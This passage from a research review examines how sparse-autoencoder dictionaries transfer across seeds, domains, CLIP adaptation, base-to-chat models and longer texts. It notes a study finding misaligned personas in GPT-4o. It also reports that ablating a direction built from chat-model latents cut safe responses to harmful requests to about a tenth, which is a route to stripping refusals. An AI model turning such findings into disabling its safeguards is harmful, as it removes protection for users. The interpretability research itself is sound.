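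The paper also proves that, given enough data, dictionaries trained on a full dataset and on a random sample of it will have the same latents if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs have the same objective, including the same weighting of different kinds of text.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all such text.
3. Training gets close to the best dictionary for its sample.
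4. There is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents.

The results on seeds show that the last two conditions can't be taken for granted. Paulo and Belrose's runs had the same objective and data, so the first two conditions can't explain why the runs disagreed. Either training stopped at different imperfect solutions, or several solutions were about equally good.

Training on a single domain makes the theorem's conditions harder to meet. A chemistry dictionary and a general one have different objectives by design, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their latents to match, however much text each is trained on. Two chemistry dictionaries trained on different samples of the same literature meet the first condition, but a small corpus may not be representative of its field. The fourth condition may not hold if the domain's features rarely appear separately in its text.

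O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical dictionaries on 49 million tokens. The closest comparison is BatchTopK at 50 million tokens, where 29% of latents were shared on Gemma, 18% on Qwen3-8B and 15% on Pythia-160M. The textbook dictionaries, trained on 1 to 10 million tokens per subject, are closer to the first row of the table. Specialised text may need fewer tokens than web text, which someone with such a corpus could test by splitting it in half, training a dictionary on each half and matching the two.

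The same study tried selecting activations for variety instead of at random. The selected activations were 19–29% longer than average on Gemma. Dictionaries trained on them recovered less of the model's loss but had better automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. A skewed sample can therefore raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less representative of ordinary text. This is a reason for caution when a domain dictionary's latents score well.

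### Adapted image models

The most direct comparison of generic and domain-matched dictionaries under changing data uses CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Researchers often train dictionaries on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested the effect of keeping the old dictionary after adapting CLIP to another kind of image with low-rank adapters. It compared the original CLIP with a generic dictionary, the adapted CLIP with the same dictionary, and the adapted CLIP with a dictionary trained on its own activations.

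As the images grew less like ImageNet, the generic dictionary's reconstruction error rose, classification accuracy after reconstruction fell, and the latents became less specific to particular image classes. Retraining the dictionary on the adapted model's activations reversed much of this decline.

This is good evidence that a dictionary can fail outside its training data, but the cause is uncertain because the images and the model change together. A domain-matched dictionary for the original CLIP would help separate the two effects. Another study of CLIP, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, found that concepts' activations changed only slightly after adaptation and that existing concepts could explain most of the gains. It adapted CLIP with learned prompts instead of low-rank adapters, and prompts may disturb the activations less.

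The first study also proposes a measure that penalises latents for being active across many classes. Researchers usually look at the images that activate a latent most strongly. These can look consistent even when the latent is weakly active on many unrelated images, and the study found that scores based on these top images can be too high when the data changes.

### From base models to chat models

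The most common kind of transfer with language models is training a dictionary on a base model and using it on the chat version. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they used a base-model dictionary to find misaligned personas in GPT-4o.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer by training one dictionary on the base version of a model and another on the chat version, using the Pile for both. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base dictionary raised the loss almost exactly as much as the chat dictionary did, though it used more active latents. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. It also failed on tokens with extremely long activation vectors, such as the marker at the start of a text. These were under 1% of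 tokens, but they hurt the results enough that the researchers excluded them from most measurements. Fine-tuning the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed the failure on these tokens and made the dictionary about as good as the chat dictionary, which was trained on 800 million tokens.

Those tests mostly changed the model and kept the text the same. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) changed the text and the model separately, in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from general text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. In the Qwen models, unexplained variance hardly rose, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations. As in the refusal experiment, changing the text had a larger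 effect than changing the version of the model.

Other studies also found that average scores change little. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base model increased the chat model's loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a Gemma Scope dictionary raised the loss by 0.863 on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 on the chat version. The dictionary worked almost as well on the chat model, but both increases are large. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found good transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every layer tested except the deepest.

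The refusal direction transferred less well. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar losses for base and chat dictionaries on Gemma, but the base dictionary's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat dictionary's. Even with the best rescaling, a similarity of 0.86 leaves 26% of the direction's squared length unexplained, while 0.98 leaves 4%. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly changes the strength of old features and adds a few new ones with little effect on the next token. If so, the loss would barely change when a dictionary missed a feature that matters for studying chat behaviour.

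After transfer, a dictionary can also reconstruct activations as well as before while its latents respond to different things. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on the same text and examined the 13–17% of tokens on which their activations differed most. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each dictionary had about 100 active latents per token, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

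Galichin and colleagues looked for latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The top 64 in the base model and the top 64 in the chat model had only 5 in common. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 latents lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly all to about a tenth. Removing one built from the base model's latents had much less effect. A description based on the base model's activity would have missed what many of these latents do in the chat model. Part of the difference may come from formatting, because the researchers measured the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break.

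### Longer texts

Position in the text can affect a dictionary's performance as much as subject does. In a 2024 experiment with a dictionary trained on sequences of 128 tokens, reconstructions preserved the model's predictions well up to about 200 tokens, then became much worse. The text came from the same kind of source throughout, so a change of topic couldn't explain the decline.

This affects any domain whose training text comes in short pieces. A dictionary trained on exam questions might work poorly on long clinical notes, even if every medical concept in the notes also appears in the questions. Plotting the cross-entropy gap against token position would reveal the problem, but averaging the gap over short test passages would not. None of the domain-dictionary studies described so far reports such a plot.

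### Four faults that a score on the target text can hide

**Poor reconstruction on general text** is the easiest problem to detect. A researcher can splice the targeted dictionary into the model, run the model on general text, and compare the results with those from a general dictionary at the same L0. The SAE Boost team made this comparison for add-ons and for fully fine-tuned dictionaries, and the refusal study includes a similar one for dictionaries trained on chat and on web text. Muhamed and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues report no equivalent test for their physics and medical dictionaries.

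**Latents that track the template** respond to how the training text is laid out. Detecting them requires two tests, one that changes the format but keeps the content, and one that changes the content but keeps the format. A latent for infectious disease should stay active when an exam question is rewritten as prose, and should be inactive on a history question in the exam's format. Muhamed and colleagues changed the format when they tested physics dictionaries on instructions as well as papers, but they measured the model's perplexity, not the activity of individual latents. The second test seems to be missing from the work on domain dictionaries.

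Testing for **latents that differ by seed** requires at least two training runs and a matched pair of general dictionaries for comparison. Makelov and colleagues partly did this for their task dictionaries and found similar latents for the order of names across seeds. Braun and colleagues compared seeds for output-trained dictionaries, but on broad text. No comparison appears to have been published for dictionaries trained on a subject such as medicine or chemistry. Add-ons would be the easiest to test, since all their latents start from random weights. Two dictionaries fine-tuned from the same general dictionary will match wherever fine-tuning changed little, so the useful comparison is between the latents that changed more.

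**A latent's meaning can shift outside the domain** even if the latent appears to fit its description perfectly inside it. The test is to write a description from domain text and use it to predict the latent's activity on other text. A latent that behaves the same way on both can still fail this test if its concept is rare in the other text. In an invented example, a latent is active on 90% of tokens that name a chemical and on 0.5% of all other tokens. In papers where 10% of tokens name a chemical, about 95% of the latent's activations are on those tokens. On web pages where one token in 10,000 names a chemical, less than 2% are.

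The textbook experiment came closest to this test, but it measured only how often the add-on's latents were active on web text, not what they responded to there. The SAE Boost team scored descriptions of its chemistry latents only on chemistry data. Neither result shows whether someone could use such a latent to monitor a chatbot's ordinary conversations without mostly getting false alarms.
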